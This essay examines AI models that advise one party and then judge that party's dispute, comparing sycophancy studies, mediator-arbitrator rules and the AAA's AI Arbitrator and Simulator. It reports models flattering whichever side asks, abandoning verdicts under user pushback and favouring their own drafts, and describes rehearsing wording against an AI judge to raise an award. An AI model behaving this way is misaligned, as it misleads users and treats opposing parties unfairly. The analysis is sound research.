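One test asks a model for its opinion of the same personal conflict twice, once from each person's side. The conflicts come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who got angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A sycophantic model tells the writer that the anger was justified and tells the mother that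 she did nothing wrong.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the test to 1,591 such pairs and allows the model to answer only that the person asking is or is not at fault. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who was asking. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so two favourable answers do not always contradict each other. But a model that finds whoever is asking not at fault would be a poor judge of a dispute in which only one party has been talking to it.

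Sycophancy can also affect what a model leaves out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one in conversations about users' real conflicts. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to suggest that the user consider that person's point of view. In the builder's chat, nobody might ask why the homeowner changed the window order until she writes her letter. By then the assistant would already have built a claim that assumes she had no good reason.

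A plausible slant may be more dangerous than an outrageous one. *Beyond Sycophancy* also reports that models moved towards views close to their own, but not towards views beyond a certain distance, which varied by model. An assistant might therefore resist a builder who blames the homeowner for all nine weeks, but go along with one who blames her for slightly more than her share.

### When the product remembers its user

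A new chat may still be biased, because stored memory can bring the builder's views into it. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, where saved notes about a user's beliefs or attributes bias an answer that should be neutral. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes notes of a user's past decisions, which a product may retrieve for a new task where they don't belong.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests whether memory makes the problem worse than rereading old chats does. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a misconception over several turns, and the model later answered a question on that subject. Across three memory systems and five models, memory made the models more sycophantic than the full chat history did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the chat.

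One proposed remedy is to draw the notes from the assistant's turns as well as the user's, which suggests that the problem comes from leaving the assistant's turns out. If the builder says that the window changes caused the whole delay, and the assistant replies that the diary does not support this for three of the weeks, a system that saves facts only from the user's messages would keep the claim and lose the correction. A judge given that note could be more one-sided than a judge given the whole conversation, although it would avoid the other problems that come with seeing everything.

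Agreement with a user's conclusions is also easier to spot than agreement with their framing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term perspective sycophancy for cases where a model adopts the user's way of looking at a subject without necessarily endorsing their opinions. The study measured this by having participants compare answers that a model gave with and without their past conversations, and rate how closely each answer reflected their perspective. A judge could rule against the builder on some of the money and still show this bias, for example by treating the window order as the main issue and asking only whether the homeowner had rebutted it.

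### Advising a party and then ruling on its dispute

None of these experiments has the same model advise a party in private and then rule on that party's dispute. They test parts of the situation separately, mostly with tasks that have no opposing side. The size and direction of the combined effect are therefore unknown. The direction is unclear because the builder's story helps his case while his admission hurts it.

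The design that Wistrich and colleagues used with judges would suit a model well. Experimenters could keep the record fixed and vary what the model saw beforehand. In one condition, it would see only the record. In another, it would first have a private conversation in which the builder gave his side but admitted nothing. Other conditions would add the admission, with and without an instruction to disregard it.

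Comparing the rulings after the innocent conversation with those based on the record alone would show how far the builder's story had influenced the model. Adding the admission would show how far the model used the secret, and adding the instruction would show how much of that influence it could set aside. A reader who had seen only the record could check the written reasons for anything that came from the conversation. The homeowner should confide in the model in half of the runs, so that a general leaning towards builders isn't mistaken for loyalty to the user. The records should also be close to evenly balanced, because if one side's case is much stronger, the model's belief could shift a lot without changing its ruling.

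## How mediators who become arbitrators handle confidences

People have combined private listening with binding judgement for decades, notably in med-arb, where one neutral (a third person independent of both sides) may serve as both mediator and arbitrator. The legal scholar Lon Fuller criticised its use in American labour disputes in 1962. Stipanowich (2021), in *Arbitration, Mediation, and Mixed Modes*, reviews the arguments, surveys and laws since then. Most of the worry is about private meetings, where the neutral hears things as a mediator that an arbitrator should not know.

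### From agreement to award

Suppose the builder and the homeowner hire a retired construction lawyer instead of using the platform's assistant. They sign an agreement that the lawyer will mediate for a day and, if they haven't settled by then, decide the claim. The lawyer's decision, called an award, will bind them both.

The day starts with a joint session, in which each side hears everything the other tells the lawyer. The lawyer then meets each side alone, in a caucus. The builder admits that his crew was on another job for three weeks, and says he would accept $30,000. The homeowner admits that she changed the window order late, and says she would pay $25,000 to settle. The two sides are only $5,000 apart, though neither knows it. As mediator, the lawyer can nudge both towards a figure in between without revealing what either one said.

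The conflict of roles begins in the caucus, but the secrets can't distort an award if the parties settle. If they don't, the lawyer becomes the arbitrator, takes evidence from both sides, and has to decide on the record, which contains neither the admissions nor the two private figures. An award of $27,500 might be an honest reading of the documents, but it is also exactly halfway between those figures, and neither party could tell whether the lawyer based it on the documents or the figures.

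This is still fairer in one respect than the builder's private chat with the assistant, because each side had a caucus and knows that the other did too.

In arb-med, someone who is already arbitrating a dispute tries to mediate it. Arb-med-arb adds a return to arbitration if the mediation fails, which brings back the problem of an arbitrator who has heard the parties' secrets. In an unusual form of arb-med, the arbitrator writes the award first, seals it in an envelope, and opens it only if the mediation fails, so nothing the parties confide during the mediation can affect the award. The builder's assistant could not easily copy this order, because it has to help write the claim before it can judge it.

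### Why parties choose one neutral

A second neutral has to learn the dispute from the beginning, and the parties pay for the time. Stipanowich quotes a New York neutral, Richard Silberberg, who was halfway through an arbitration when the pandemic hit. The claimant was out of work and demand for the respondents' services had disappeared. Their lawyers asked Silberberg to mediate because they didn't want to brief anyone else and their clients didn't want to pay for it. They also trusted him, and parties often want someone they already trust to finish resolving the dispute.

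Limbury (2017), in *Hybrid Dispute Resolution Processes*, similarly argues that combining the roles of mediator and arbitrator offers flexibility, speed and economy, and that the concerns about doing so can be overcome.

Having the same person mediate and arbitrate also puts more pressure on the parties to settle, which supporters call the "big stick". Suppose the homeowner thinks an independent arbitrator would award the builder about $20,000. If a mediator who won't decide the case suggests $30,000, she will probably refuse. If the suggestion comes from the person who will decide it, she can reasonably expect an award near $30,000, and she may accept even though the merits haven't changed.

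Whether that is efficient or coercive depends on how good the suggestion was. The pressure can also start before any mediation. Stipanowich was one of several experts asked to advise on an arbitration worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in which the arbitrator kept asking the parties to let him mediate. One party feared that the arbitrator would punish a refusal in his award.

In a 2014 survey of the International Academy of Mediators, more than 60% of respondents said they had served as both mediator and arbitrator in the same dispute. Of the 74 who rated that experience, 50 called it generally satisfactory, 13 mixed and 11 generally unsatisfactory. But these were the neutrals' own opinions. A party who lost because of something the other side said in a private caucus might have answered differently, if it knew that was the reason.

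Supporters add that mediators who have heard confidences seldom have to go back to arbitrating. Silberberg has done arb-med-arb about ten times and had to do so only once. This is a fair point about frequency, but it doesn't reduce the harm when an arbitrator does decide a case after hearing a party's secrets. Some of the other cases may also have settled partly because the parties knew Silberberg could impose a decision if they didn't.

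### What goes wrong in the caucus

People may tell a mediator less if they know that the mediator might later judge them, and they have a reason to perform to influence that judgment. One American lawyer went through thirteen sessions with a mediator who would make findings of fact for the court if the talks failed. The lawyer said both sides spent the sessions putting on a show for the mediator.

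The mediator's own remarks can mislead too. Stipanowich describes a construction dispute in which a subcontractor claimed extra pay for changes that had delayed its work, and the general contractor claimed damages for late completion. The subcontractor's team left the private sessions convinced that the mediator was on its side, so when the mediation failed, it readily agreed to let the mediator arbitrate. The subcontractor then went through with a merger it had been negotiating during the mediation, partly because the merging companies expected to win the arbitration, and they entered the expected award as an asset on the balance sheet.

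The arbitrator ruled for the general contractor, relying in part on information that the subcontractor had shared in caucus and that nobody had raised at the hearing. The merger failed in litigation, and the subcontractor eventually declared bankruptcy.

This is one anecdote, and the subcontractor might have lost anyway. But the builder could easily make the same mistake. After an hour with an assistant that has accepted his account of the delay and turned it into an organized claim, he has good reason to expect it to rule for him, and he may forget what else he told it.

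### An experiment with real disputes

Stipanowich notes that much of the debate over med-arb is theoretical. One exception is *Third-Party Intervention* (McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt, 1987), a field experiment that randomly assigned disputants and mediators at a community mediation centre to three procedures. The procedures differed in what would happen if the parties failed to agree. In plain mediation, the hearing ended. In same-neutral med-arb, the mediator decided the case. In different-neutral med-arb, someone who had not attended the mediation decided it.

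Parties who knew that the mediator might decide the case did more problem solving, and were less hostile and competitive, than parties in mediation alone. Parties who expected a different person to decide fell in between. Mediators in that middle group were less involved throughout the session than mediators in the other two groups, perhaps because someone else would decide the case if mediation failed.

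So there is some experimental support for the big stick. But McGillicuddy and colleagues studied how people behaved during the mediation, not whether the decisions that followed were fair. People who behave well in front of a future judge may also be partly putting on the kind of show that the American lawyer complained about.

*The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) examines what people say in caucus, using hearings that appear to come from the same experiment. The disputes were between people such as neighbours, former friends and relatives, often over money, property or behaviour. Observers in the room coded each statement, defined as everything a person said before someone else spoke, up to 30 seconds. The table compares joint sessions with caucuses in the 27 hearings that had both and had complete data on the parties.

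| What the parties' statements contained | Joint session | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing or an angry display | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| A hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Praise of oneself | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| An attack on the other side's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Criticism of the other side's behaviour | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Other persuasive arguments | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| A new proposal | 3.2% | 5.6% |
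| Information of any kind | 47.8% | 54.6% |

The differences for angry displays and for criticism of behaviour fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When the other side was out of the room, people calmed down, gave more information and came up with more ideas, which is why mediators like caucuses. People also praised themselves and attacked the other side's character about twice as often. Welton and colleagues think many of these statements were probably less than truthful, but they couldn't check. A mediator can treat such talk as bargaining, but an arbitrator who has heard it may have trouble ignoring it when deciding the case. The figures come from hearings of all kinds, so they don't show whether people exaggerate more when the mediator may later judge them.

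The mediators also behaved differently in caucus. They spoke well of the two sides' positions about equally often in joint sessions, but in caucus they spoke well of the complainant's position three times as often as the respondent's, whichever side was in the room. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, it differs from the sycophancy of AI models, which might leave both parties overconfident by praising each one's case in private.

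### Four legal answers

The United Nations model law on commercial mediation forbids a mediator from arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree to it. Most countries have no legislation on combining the two roles, but a few have written detailed rules.

| Place | Can one person do both jobs? | What has to happen before that person arbitrates after a failed mediation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Yes, if all parties consent in writing | The arbitrator discloses material secrets to all other parties |
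| Singapore | Yes, if all parties consent in writing | The arbitrator discloses material secrets to all other parties |
| New South Wales | Yes, if the parties agree | All parties consent again in writing, and the arbitrator discloses material secrets |
| Brazil | No | Someone else arbitrates |

Section 33 of Hong Kong's Arbitration Ordinance, as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, allows an arbitrator to mediate if all parties consent in writing and none withdraws consent. The arbitration stops during the mediation. The arbitrator may meet the parties separately and must keep what they say confidential. But if the mediation fails, the arbitrator must tell all the other parties "as much of that information as the arbitrator considers is material" before the arbitration resumes.

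In the builder's case, the retired lawyer would have to tell the homeowner about the idle crew and the builder about the homeowner's admission on the windows, so that each could respond. The private settlement figures are more difficult, because what the builder would accept is not evidence of what he is owed, and the lawyer might honestly consider it immaterial and keep quiet. Yet when Wistrich and colleagues tested sitting judges, learning a settlement demand shifted their awards. The duty covers what the arbitrator considers relevant, which may leave out some of what influences the arbitrator.

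The ordinance also has a gap in its disclosure duty. Section 33 imposes the duty on an arbitrator who starts mediating after the arbitration has begun. Section 32 covers ordinary med-arb, where the parties agree in advance that the mediator will arbitrate if necessary. It prevents them from objecting solely because the arbitrator used to be the mediator, but it contains no disclosure duty of its own. An assistant that helps first and judges later looks more like the section 32 case.

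Singapore's statutes impose almost the same duty as section 33, which Stipanowich calls "draconian". Parties have good reason to withhold confidences from a mediator who may later have to disclose them. He expects the rule to lead people to mediate without caucuses or to avoid med-arb altogether. Singapore's statutes also allow a party to withdraw consent, but don't make clear whether this ends only the mediation or also the arbitrator's authority to resume arbitrating.

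New South Wales applies section 27D of a uniform Australian act, which requires a second written consent, "given on or after the termination of the mediation", before a mediator can resume as arbitrator. In *Ku-ring-gai Council v Ichor Constructions* (2018), an arbitrator obtained both parties' written consent to propose a settlement as a mediator. The proposal failed, and the arbitration continued with both parties taking part, but neither signed a second consent. The court held that their willing participation did not count as consent, so the arbitrator's authority had ended and the award was invalid.

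Brazil's Mediation Act of 2015 has a much simpler rule. A mediator "cannot act as arbitrator" in a conflict that he or she has mediated. Stipanowich considers the ban an undue restriction on businesses, but thinks one may suit consumers and employees who have no lawyer or little bargaining power. The homeowner, who wrote her own letter and accepted the platform's assistant to save money, seems closer to the second group.

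### What professional bodies advise

In 2001, a commission of more than fifty lawyers and arbitrators, sponsored by the CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution, generally discouraged parties from using one person as both mediator and arbitrator. It recommended that parties who do so anyway sign an informed written agreement waiving the right to challenge the award because one person held both roles. It also recommended that this person respect the confidences, decide on the formal record, and step down if they cannot. Under a draft protocol attached to the commission's report, arbitrators who join settlement talks should take care not "to add subconsciously to the record" and should not hint at how they see the evidence.

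In 2009, a commission of CEDR, a dispute-resolution body in London, said arbitrators could give both parties a preliminary opinion of the case, since this can help them settle. It said arbitrators should avoid private meetings with one party unless every court that might review the award accepts the practice, or the parties explicitly consent to it and its consequences. The consent should also specify whether the arbitrator will disclose any secrets to all parties for comment or disregard them. CEDR makes a second consent after the mediation optional.

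The Prague Rules of 2018, a set of guidelines for international arbitration, require all parties to consent in writing before an arbitrator mediates and again before the arbitrator resumes arbitrating. They give little guidance on what should happen between the two consents.

German arbitrators often promote settlement without caucuses. They comment on the strengths and weaknesses of a case in front of both sides, and some propose terms if the parties agree. Jan Schäfer, a German arbitrator, expects most of his colleagues to hesitate before meeting a party alone, because it could endanger the other side's right to be heard. In one survey, German respondents reported that 69% of their arbitrated cases settled, compared with 33% for American respondents. Differences in legal culture could explain much of that gap, but caucuses don't seem essential to settlement.

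Giving an opinion in front of both parties avoids the problem of secrets, but it can make the arbitrator feel committed to that opinion. Rombach and Shalbanava, two commentators on the Prague Rules, think arbitrators are often too reluctant to change a view they have already shared because they fear looking weak or indecisive. A model has no such reputation to protect, but it may still rate its own earlier work too kindly when it judges in the same conversation.

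### Awards that losing parties challenged

A court can intervene most easily when the secret appears in the award itself. In *Bowden v. Weickert* (2003), an Ohio court set aside an award because the arbitrator had earlier mediated the negotiations and based the award on terms rejected there.

*Gao Haiyan v Keeneye Holdings* was less clear. Arbitrators in mainland China tried to settle a dispute, failed, and then issued an award. Clifford Chance's *Shenanigans in Shangri-La* (2011) recounts how the mediators wined and dined a friend of one party and asked the friend to "work on" that party to accept their proposal. When the winning side tried to enforce the award in Hong Kong, the judge refused because he thought these events would make a fair-minded observer see a real risk of bias, as HSF Kramer's *Hong Kong courts consider the mediation arbitration procedure* (2011) explains.

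The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in December 2011, according to Mondaq's *Med-Arb and bias* (2011). Hong Kong courts must enforce such an award unless doing so would violate the "most basic notions of morality and justice", a standard quoted by Hogan Lovells (2011). The appeal judges did not think enforcing this award would violate them.

A party who objects to how a neutral combined the roles therefore can't count on a court to undo the result. The losing side in Keeneye could at least cite a dinner as evidence. If the builder's remark only affects how the assistant reads the site diary, the award may not show that the remark had any influence.

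### What the rules assume about memory

These rules have to work for a neutral who cannot forget on request. Once the retired lawyer has heard about the idle crew in the caucus, the parties can only accept the risk, share the information or find someone else. A platform can come close to making a model forget by starting a fresh context that contains the record and nothing from the builder's chat, provided that stored memory doesn't put the remark back. Each rule is therefore useful for different things when the neutral is a model.

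Asking the parties to consent to a risk makes sense when removing it is expensive. Replacing the lawyer means finding and paying someone new, who then has to learn the case. A fresh copy of the assistant can read the same documents in minutes, so most of the saving that justifies med-arb among people disappears, along with the best reason for asking the homeowner to take the risk.

Consent also assumes that the parties know roughly what they are agreeing to. Most people have some idea of how other people handle secrets. But if the homeowner reads only "The platform's assistant will decide", she can't know whether the judge will be the same chat, a new chat with saved notes, or a fresh copy of the model, or even that the assistant drafted the claim. A consent form would have to explain all of this for her signature to mean much.

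**Renewed consent** lets a party back out after saying too much. Whether the neutral is a human or a model, it protects the builder better than the homeowner, because he knows what he confided and she doesn't. It costs less with a model, since very little money is wasted if a party refuses. But the builder may misjudge his position and, like the subcontractor, sign happily because the neutral has been so encouraging.

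A no-caucus rule bars the mediator from meeting privately with either party, so the mediator never learns a secret it would later have to forget. An AI mediator could follow the rule by working in a shared chat that both parties read, and this would protect them as well as it does with a human mediator. But the rule would exclude an assistant that drafts a claim for one side, because that work is private. A shared chat also doesn't address the mediator's commitment to its own earlier proposals. If an AI proposes $30,000 there and later arbitrates in the same chat, it can still see that proposal.

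The disclosure rule depends more on human memory than any of the other rules. The law requires the arbitrator to reveal what the builder said in confidence because the arbitrator would otherwise know something the homeowner can't answer. If an AI judge can start without the builder's chat, there is no need to reveal it. The homeowner may feel worse off, since disclosure would have given her a good argument about the three weeks, but the rule exists to make up for knowledge that a judge with a fresh context doesn't have.

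If the judge does keep the private chat, disclosure is easier in one way, because the platform may have the exact text, while a person has to reconstruct a caucus from memory and notes. But disclosing the whole chat would expose everything the builder told his helper, including much that has nothing to do with the delay. If the model instead selects what is material, it faces the same difficulty as the lawyer, because it may not be able to tell which details are influencing it.

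CPR and CEDR advise neutrals to withdraw if they doubt their own impartiality, which assumes that they would notice a problem. The experiments with judges give little reason to think they would, and a model's account of its own impartiality may be no more reliable. But the platform can check by comparing the model's rulings with and without the private chat, which nobody can do with a person.

Brazil requires the arbitrator to be a different person from the mediator, and a protocol used by Singapore's arbitration and mediation centres prefers this. Separating the roles may lose some of the good behaviour that McGillicuddy and colleagues saw when the mediator would also be the judge, though nobody knows whether people would behave better for an AI system that might later judge them.

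Requiring a new person as arbitrator ensures that the arbitrator has no memory of the dispute and has different habits from the mediator. With AI models, a fresh context removes the secrets but not the habits, and a different model may still receive notes from the builder's chat. To get what the parties get by hiring a second lawyer, the platform has to change both the context and the model.

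## Arbitration, hiring and peer review with one model on both sides

The American Arbitration Association has one AI tool that drafts awards and another that shows a party how such an award might come out. A party that uses both can learn in advance how its judge reasons, without having to share a conversation with it. Job applicants and researchers can gain a similar advantage, often without knowing it, when they write with the same model that an employer or peer reviewer uses to assess their work.

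### How the AI Arbitrator handles a claim

Suppose the builder takes his $48,000 claim to the American Arbitration Association. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), he files online and pays $2,500, and the homeowner has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If she refuses, he gets a refund, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract requires it. If she agrees, he submits a statement with his evidence and any legal authority, she submits hers, and he may reply. Each step takes up to ten business days. The AI Arbitrator summarises each side's submissions, and both sides can comment on the summaries.

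The AI Arbitrator also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system then lists the key issues for that person to edit, analyses each one, takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis, and drafts an award. The human arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite the draft before signing it. The parties see only the signed award, so the homeowner couldn't tell how much of the draft the arbitrator had changed.

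The association says the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". This is true in that a draft has no force until a person signs it. But under the association's rules, both parties also consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision in the case", which fairly describes a draft award that includes reasons and a sum of money.

The tool opened in November 2025 for construction disputes and now takes commercial ones too. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 add that the platform takes only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California.

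There is little evidence yet of how well the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The association now cites "early results" for savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the tool opened, and attributed them to early testing.

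### How the Resolution Simulator works

According to the American Arbitration Association, one party can use its *Resolution Simulator* alone by uploading the claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authority for both sides. The AI identifies and summarises the issues, which the user checks and edits. It then analyses each issue, citing the documents, and gives a non-binding simulated decision without any human arbitrator taking part.

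The association announced the Simulator in March 2026. The law firm Dechert expected it to launch in June, but the association's product page lists August as the launch month. The Simulator covers documents-only commercial and construction cases, but not international disputes or disputes between health insurers and medical providers.

The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Neutral in the Machine* infers that parties will use the Simulator once an arbitration has begun, because the tool needs both sides' documents. But the association also recommends it for assessing a dispute before filing, and for "testing strategies" before, during or outside a binding arbitration.

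A builder who runs a simulation before filing has no reply from the homeowner, so he has to write her side himself. The association calls the tool "neutral by design" because it considers both sides' arguments, but here the builder would have written both. If he leaves out her best point, the simulated decision will probably be too favorable to him. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog also warns that the AI may reinforce the narrative of whoever submits the material.

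### How far apart the two tools are

The American Arbitration Association's June 2026 article, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, says that the AI Arbitrator and the Simulator are distinct products. The AI Arbitrator is used in a process that both parties have joined, and a person issues the result. The Simulator helps one party plan, assess its case and prepare for settlement. The association warns that confusing the two creates expectations that neither tool can meet.

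The Simulator and the AI Arbitrator differ in purpose and legal effect, but the American Arbitration Association promoted their shared reasoning as the Simulator's main attraction when it announced the tool. A simulation that reasoned differently would be less useful to a party preparing for the AI Arbitrator. The tools also share a platform. Since July 2026, users have been able to log in once, choose arbitration or simulated arbitration, and switch between them from the same list of cases.

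The rules suggest that the AI Arbitrator can't read old simulations, even with a shared login. Both the AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the position, argument and evidence in a party's submissions, which excludes anything the builder typed into the Simulator unless he files it again. The rules also promise confidentiality and "limited and secure" AI access to case data.

However, the rules govern what the arbitrators may consider, and they don't mention the Simulator or set a date for deleting anything. The association's product pages don't describe a technical barrier between the two tools' data either. The homeowner would have trouble checking, because the rules don't require anyone to tell her that the builder ran a simulation. The duty to disclose past dealings with a party falls on the human arbitrator, who may not know about the simulation.

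Even if no data passed between the two tools, they would still reason in the same way. The builder could use the Simulator to learn how the AI Arbitrator is likely to read his claim, while the homeowner could not unless she used it too.

### SCC Express, where the assessor may become the arbitrator

The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute offers SCC Express, an early assessment by a person, which the Kluwer Arbitration Blog compares with the Simulator. Both parties must agree to use SCC Express. The institute appoints a neutral by the same criteria it uses for arbitrators. The neutral sets a timetable, holds a hearing if one seems useful, and delivers a reasoned assessment within 21 days of receiving the case. The parties can then treat the assessment as advice, agree to make it contractually binding, or appoint the same neutral as arbitrator to confirm it in an enforceable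 award.

| | AI Arbitrator | Resolution Simulator | SCC Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Both parties | One party | Both parties |
| Who reaches the decision | AI drafts, a person revises and signs | AI | A person |
| Who sees the reasoning | Both see the final award | The user | Both parties |
| Can it bind the parties? | Yes | No | Yes, if both agree |

SCC Express has the more obvious conflict of roles, because the same person openly assesses the dispute and can then serve as arbitrator. An arbitrator asked to confirm their own assessment is unlikely to find it wrong. But the parties have already read the assessment, and they appoint the neutral as arbitrator because they want it confirmed. Each side could also respond to the other before the neutral reached a view, so neither side gets a private preview of that view.

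The Simulator never formally becomes the arbitrator, so no rule about appointing neutrals applies to it. It gives the party using it a private advantage. That party can also show a favourable simulated decision to the other side to press for a settlement, a concern raised on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog for cases where one party has far more resources. The homeowner might well give more weight to a document from the association's own system than to a letter from the builder's lawyer.

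### Rehearsing before the judge

Lawyers already rehearse cases before colleagues who play the judges. This helps them find gaps in the case and often improves the real argument. If the builder learns from a simulated decision that he has no proof he gave notice of the delay, and he then finds the email, the arbitrator will have a more complete record.

But rehearsal can also improve a claim's chances without making the claim any stronger. Suppose the first simulated decision awards the builder $33,000 because the site diary doesn't explain three of the nine weeks. He doesn't mention the other job. He moves the emails about the windows to the front, describes the empty weeks as "sequencing", and runs the case again, and the award rises to $42,000. He has added no evidence, but he has learned which gap reduced the award and how to word the claim to hide it.

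A simple model shows how much of such a gain would carry over to the real decision. Suppose the judge scores the strength of each claim out of 100, and that:

Score = merits + wording + luck

"Wording" is the judge's repeatable reaction to how a draft reads. It varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 4 points. "Luck" is the change in score when the same judge reads the same draft again, and has a standard deviation of 3 points. Together they give a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If both follow a bell curve and the drafts vary independently, the best of ten drafts will score about 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, above the average draft.

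When the judge reads the winning draft again for the real decision, the luck starts afresh. The part that lasts is the share of the variance that comes from wording:

7.7 × 4² / (4² + 3²) = 7.7 × 0.64 ≈ 4.9 points

The builder has gained almost five points although his case is no stronger. If the homeowner also rehearses but tries only two drafts, she gains about 1.8 points, so giving both sides access narrows the gap without closing it. The builder's expected gain would be zero if the real judge's reactions to wording were unrelated to the simulated judge's. The verdict therefore depends partly on how much access each side had to the judge.

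The standard deviations here are invented. The association's product page gives no figure for how often a simulated decision matches the later award, so the real gain could be much smaller or larger. The gain depends largely on how much the quality of the advocacy affects an AI judge's decision.

### How far a better advocate moves an AI judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured that reaction on hard legal questions. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote several arguments for each side of every case, 1,200 in all. Twenty model judges then decided cases after reading the facts and one argument per side, with the two arguments always written by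 different advocates. The same model at two reasoning settings counted as two judges.

Since the advocates took either side at random, a judge that ignored advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that even split:

Persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 75%.

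Advocates could persuade every judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the range was 63% to 91%. But the judges did not simply follow the advocate, since each still significantly favoured one party in between 40% and 93% of the cases across the mix of advocates.

The table gives results for five of the judges. The first column of figures comes from trials in which the advocates had not seen the arguments from the real case. The other columns come from follow-up tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

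| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the parties swapped order | Verdicts that changed after an argument for the other side only | The same, with the judge's own first verdict in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
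| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

With GPT-5.1 as judge, swapping the strongest and weakest advocates would raise a party's average chance of winning from 28% to 72%. That is a large effect for a factor unrelated to which side the party is on.

A low figure in the first column isn't always good. GPT-5 nano looks the hardest to sway, but it reversed 58% of its verdicts when the two parties appeared in the opposite order. It was also swayed 82% of the time when it was given only one side's argument. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the smallest models probably could not tell the better argument from the worse one. Gemini's low figures look more like the result of independent judgment.

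The last two columns are relevant to the builder's chat. GPT-5.1 kept its first verdict slightly more often when that verdict was in the conversation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. When a user argued against its verdict, Claude abandoned it 55% of the time if the verdict was in the conversation, compared with 11% if Claude had only the facts and the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, and note that it matters less when two parties argue for opposite outcomes. A judge that stays in a chat with one party could therefore hold to its earlier position too firmly or drop it too easily, depending on the model.

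### Whether better arguments or better phrasing won

A judge should respond to a good legal point, so some persuadability is healthy. To test how much of the persuasion came from content, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other, after showing one copy the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Judges also tended to be easier to sway on American cases than on Irish ones, and models probably know more American law. Both results suggest that content matters somewhat, but neither shows that it is the main reason judges are persuaded.

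Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side. They agreed on only 100, which shows how subjective the task is. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The AI judges apparently gave weight to something the graduates didn't think important.

Some of those reactions differ from judge to judge. The side that made more separate arguments won 59% of the time before a small Qwen model, but 43% before Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning. So padding a claim with extra points would help before one judge and hurt before the other. A party can't exploit this if it knows only that "an AI" will decide, but if it can rehearse before the same AI, it can find a version that works without knowing why.

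The study does not test rehearsal itself, because no advocate could revise after seeing a verdict. Its cases also involve contested law, where either answer is defensible. A factual dispute, such as whether a crew was on site, may leave less room for persuasion. But rehearsal depends on judges being sensitive to advocacy, and the judges in the study were, including the strongest models.

### What the human arbitrator can correct

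A human arbitrator who revises the AI's draft is the main safeguard against this. The builder has tuned his claim to the AI, but a person may find the word "sequencing" evasive. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, doubts that this check will be strong enough. People who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors (automation bias), so an arbitrator could slip from deciding cases into approving drafts.

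The arbitrator can check whether the draft follows from the documents, but can't see the draft the AI would have written if the homeowner had been the one to rehearse. An award that leans toward the better-prepared side may therefore look sound.

Gorer also worries about the training data. The AI Arbitrator was trained on the association's past awards, about 1,400 documents-only construction cases according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025). If those awards favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the drafts may repeat the pattern. Users of the Simulator can discover such patterns through trial and error, even though the awards are mostly confidential. That could be useful to the public if researchers did it, but the product is aimed at businesses and legal teams preparing their own disputes.

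### Applications written with the model that screens them

Job applicants can rehearse without a commercial simulator by pasting a job advert and their CV into a public chatbot, asking for a score, and revising until the score is high. If the employer screens with the same model, the applicant has practised on the model that will assess the application, though without knowing the employer's exact instructions.

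A model may favour a party's work simply because the party used the same model to write it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models produce versions of CVs that people had written, and then had models choose between versions. The models preferred their own versions to those written by people and, less strongly, to those from other models.

They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with CVs written by people, and the gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 applicants with human-written CVs were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 would be shortlisted with the screening model's help.

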